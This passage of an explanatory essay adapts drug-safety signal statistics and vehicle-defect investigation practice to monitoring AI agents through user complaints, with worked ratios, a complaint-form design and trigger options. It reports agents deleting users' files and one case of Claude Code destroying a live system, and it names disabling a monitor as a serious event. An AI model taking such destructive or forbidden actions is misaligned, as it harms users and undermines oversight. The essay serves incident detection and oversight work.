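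A ratio of 4.5 does not mean that the model is 4.5 times as likely to delete files. Suppose the developer fixed some unrelated faults and other complaints about the model fell from 170 to 70. Deletion would then make up 30 per cent of reports about the model, and the ratio would double to 9 even though the product had improved. Cutroneo and colleagues criticise researchers who use such ratios to estimate how common a side effect is or to rank drugs by safety.

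Statistical screening has proved useful for deciding where to look. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reported that it could have detected drug safety issues earlier than routine methods in about 54 per cent of the cases studied. But somebody has to follow up the results. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of published signals from such methods.

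### How publicity and different users distort the ratio

Publicity can raise or lower the ratio. If a viral post about lost files prompts 20 more users to report deletions by the model, deletions rise to 50 of the model's 220 reports and the ratio rises to 6.8, even if the model behaves as before. If the publicity is instead about the model being rude and prompts 200 more complaints about rudeness, the ratio falls to 2.25. General publicity that doubled every kind of complaint about the model would leave the ratio at 4.5.

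Drug researchers use the term "notoriety bias" for the extra reports that come in after a problem has been publicised. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds legal cases and duplicate reports as other sources of distortion. An investigator can partly correct for publicity by recalculating the ratio using only the reports that arrived before the publicity began.

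Differences between users can produce a high ratio even if the model is no worse than others. Suppose most people who report problems with this model are programmers, while most reports about other models come from chatbot users. A chatbot without access to files can't delete them. The same illustrative reports might then divide as follows.

| Who reported | Deletion reports, this model | Deletion reports, other models | Ratio |
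|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 30 of 180 | 50 of 300 | 1.0 |
| Other users | 0 of 20 | 10 of 1,500 | 0 |
| Everyone | 30 of 200 | 60 of 1,800 | 4.5 |

Among programmers, deletion makes up the same share of reports for this model as for the others. The European Medicines Agency says that analysing such subgroups separately gives clearly better results in large international databases, but perhaps not in small ones. Only 20 reports here come from other users, so a single deletion report would raise their ratio from 0 to 7.5.

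The ratio also depends on which products the model is compared with. If a popular rival began deleting files and drew 300 complaints, the original model's ratio would fall below 1. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, the drug methylphenidate accounted for 51.3 per cent of the reports being compared. Comparing the other drugs with methylphenidate alone amplified their signals 4.8-fold. An investigator of AI agents should likewise repeat the calculation without the most reported product. That still won't reveal a fault that every agent shares equally, because the ratio would be about 1 for all of them.

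### What counts as the same fault

NHTSA's definition of a common fault relies on similar parts and similar conditions. An agent's behaviour depends on the user's prompt, the available tools and the model version, so the 40 deletions may all have happened under different conditions.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: the system, such as its training or standing instructions; the context, such as the task and tools; and what it calls cognitive errors, such as overlooking an instruction. The last term describes observable mistakes and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

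In the example, 25 complaints might come from sessions so long that the software had dropped the user's instruction from the model's input. Ten might involve a tool that followed shortcuts into other folders, and five might involve ambiguous requests. The first 25 share a fault, even though the users' projects and the wording of their instructions differed.

Engineers can test this explanation by replaying the sessions in a copy of the original environment, with and without the missing instruction. This is easier than reproducing a car crash. But models don't always respond in the same way, so one replay without the fault is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If the fault appears in 3 per cent of replays, engineers need about 100 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

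There may be no faulty component to find. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of security incidents involving agents should contain. It points out that an incident can arise from the interaction of components that each work as expected. Replays can still show which combination is dangerous, and the developer can withdraw it.

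### Software that changes during the investigation

NHTSA's target for a preliminary evaluation is 120 days, and a developer might replace an agent's model more than once in that time. An investigation of only one version would soon be out of date. NHTSA handled this in its investigation of Tesla's traffic violations by defining the alleged defect as a behaviour and asking which version each car was running. A developer could do the same and save the sessions that failed as tests for later versions.

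The evidence may disappear even sooner than the model. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers to store nothing by default. If a user complained 20 days after losing a file and an investigator took two weeks to reply, a 30-day log would be gone. A complaint should therefore automatically stop the developer from deleting that session's records.

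### One model in many products

A developer may sell the same model to hundreds of companies that build their own agents with it. Each company sees only its own complaints and might have too few to notice a pattern. ARC's inflators caused a similar difficulty because 13 carmakers had installed them.

Complaints can also help investigators find the cause if each one records both the product and the model. If deletions occur in many products that use one model, the model is the likely cause. If they occur in one product whichever model it uses, the cause is more likely to be the product's own code. The remedy should depend on the cause, since withdrawing a model from every customer would be a poor response to a bug in one company's software.

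### Faked complaints and harm that users cannot see

In the example, 40 fake complaints would double the apparent rate. A competitor could write them in an afternoon, perhaps with an AI model's help. The best safeguard is a session identifier, which the developer can match to a log. An investigator would need direct access to some of those logs, because a developer might otherwise dismiss genuine complaints as fakes. Organised complaints can also be genuine, as when 40 customers who have each had an incident meet on a forum and agree to report the same fault.

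Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could also submit carefully designed fake reports and then use the published totals to work out confidential details of a competitor's incident. An agency that published totals would need to avoid very small categories.

Harm that users cannot see is a harder problem. Even with medicines, people may report striking events more readily than inconspicuous ones, as *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* notes. People can't report harm they don't know about, so investigators also need log searches and third parties' reports, and they shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

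### When one event is enough

Some events are too serious to wait for a trend before investigating. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code ran a single command that destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of students' work. Drug regulators list certain serious events in advance. The European Medicines Agency recommends that assessors review every report of a "designated medical event", regardless of the statistics, because medicines usually cause these events or because the events are too important to miss.

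A list for agents might include disabling a monitor, breaking into another organisation's systems and permanently destroying data. It would have to be short to limit false alarms. The European Medicines Agency cautions that prioritising every report that mentions a death could produce many of them, since patients also die of other causes. Similarly, a lost database is not always the agent's fault. A single report of a listed event should therefore lead to an immediate review of the logs, and to the agent's suspension if the logs support the report.

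NHTSA can also shorten its usual process for a severe or rapidly developing risk. An AI developer has even more reason to do so, because the same fault may be present in millions of sessions a day.

### What a complaint form should collect

Drivers often named the wrong part on NHTSA's old form, so a form for AI agents shouldn't ask users for a diagnosis. Users know what they asked for and what they lost, and the software can supply most of the technical details.

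| Source | What to record |
|---|---|
| User | What they asked for, what they had forbidden, what happened, and when |
| User | What they lost, whether they recovered it, and whether the agent told them |
| Software, automatically | Session identifier, product, and exact model and system version |
| Software, automatically | Tools available, tools used, permissions, and whether a person approved the action |
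| Developer, kept for investigators | Full inputs and outputs, standing instructions, written reasoning, memory, command logs and recent changes |

Most of the technical fields come from Ezell and colleagues and from Pustozerova and colleagues. Recording the exact version lets investigators group incidents and replay them. Recording both the available tools and the tools used matters because an agent may have had permission to delete files throughout a project without needing it. The remedy might then be to remove the permission, regardless of why the agent used it.

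Pustozerova and colleagues also want a record of how much autonomy the agent was designed to have and how much it had at the time of the incident. An agent that deletes a folder after its user clicks "approve" poses a different problem from one that deletes it without asking. If several agents worked together, the record should show which one gave the order and on whose behalf. Pustozerova and colleagues also want records that an agent cannot easily alter.

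Sidhu and colleagues suggest making some questions optional, such as how many people an incident harmed, because the person reporting it may not know. They also mention letting people mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. The form should accept near misses too, such as a deletion that the user stopped in time. Industries with mature safety systems routinely collect near-miss reports, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

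Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports avoid free text to protect privacy, and use broad categories instead. But broad categories would have lost the most useful detail in the Cobalt complaints, the knee touching the key. A sensible compromise would be to let investigators read the full account while publishing a redacted version, as NHTSA does with drivers' complaints.

People without an account need a shorter form. Someone who receives an abusive message from an unknown agent can supply the message, the time and perhaps a network address, but not a session identifier. A form that required the identifier would exclude the people who have the most trouble getting a developer's attention.

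### Choosing a trigger

A regulator or developer could start an investigation on the basis of a count, a rate, a ratio or a single severe event.

| Trigger | What it requires | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Complaints | 40 in a week | Ignores how much people use the agent |
| Rate | Complaints, sessions and the share reported | From 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 350 | Depends heavily on the share reported |
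| Ratio | Reports about several models | 4.5 | Misses faults that all models share |
| Single severe event | One report and its log | None so far | Misses common faults that do moderate harm |

A complaint count is the easiest measure to apply and the least informative. For an agent with 2,000 sessions a day, the same 40 complaints would mean one incident in every 350 sessions if every affected user complained, and a higher rate if some did not.

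A rate is the best guide to how dangerous the fault is, but outsiders can't calculate it without the developer's figures. They can calculate a ratio, which a regulator could use to decide when to ask for those figures. The Observatory might be able to start calculating ratios now, since it already identifies the product and the type of action when it merges duplicate posts. It would first need to separate coding agents from chatbots, and its ratios would describe only the incidents it had selected.

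The right threshold also depends on what the developer does when the evidence reaches it. If the developer only reviews logs, a false alarm takes some staff time, so the threshold can be low. Withdrawing the agent would interrupt the work of everyone who uses it, and 40 unverified complaints or a ratio of 4.5 would not justify that. But users would keep losing files while the developer waited for more evidence. If users report one incident in 100, the agent in the example wrongly deletes files in about 570 sessions a day. While investigators check the logs, the developer could require users to approve every deletion, which would prevent many of the losses without withdrawing the agent.
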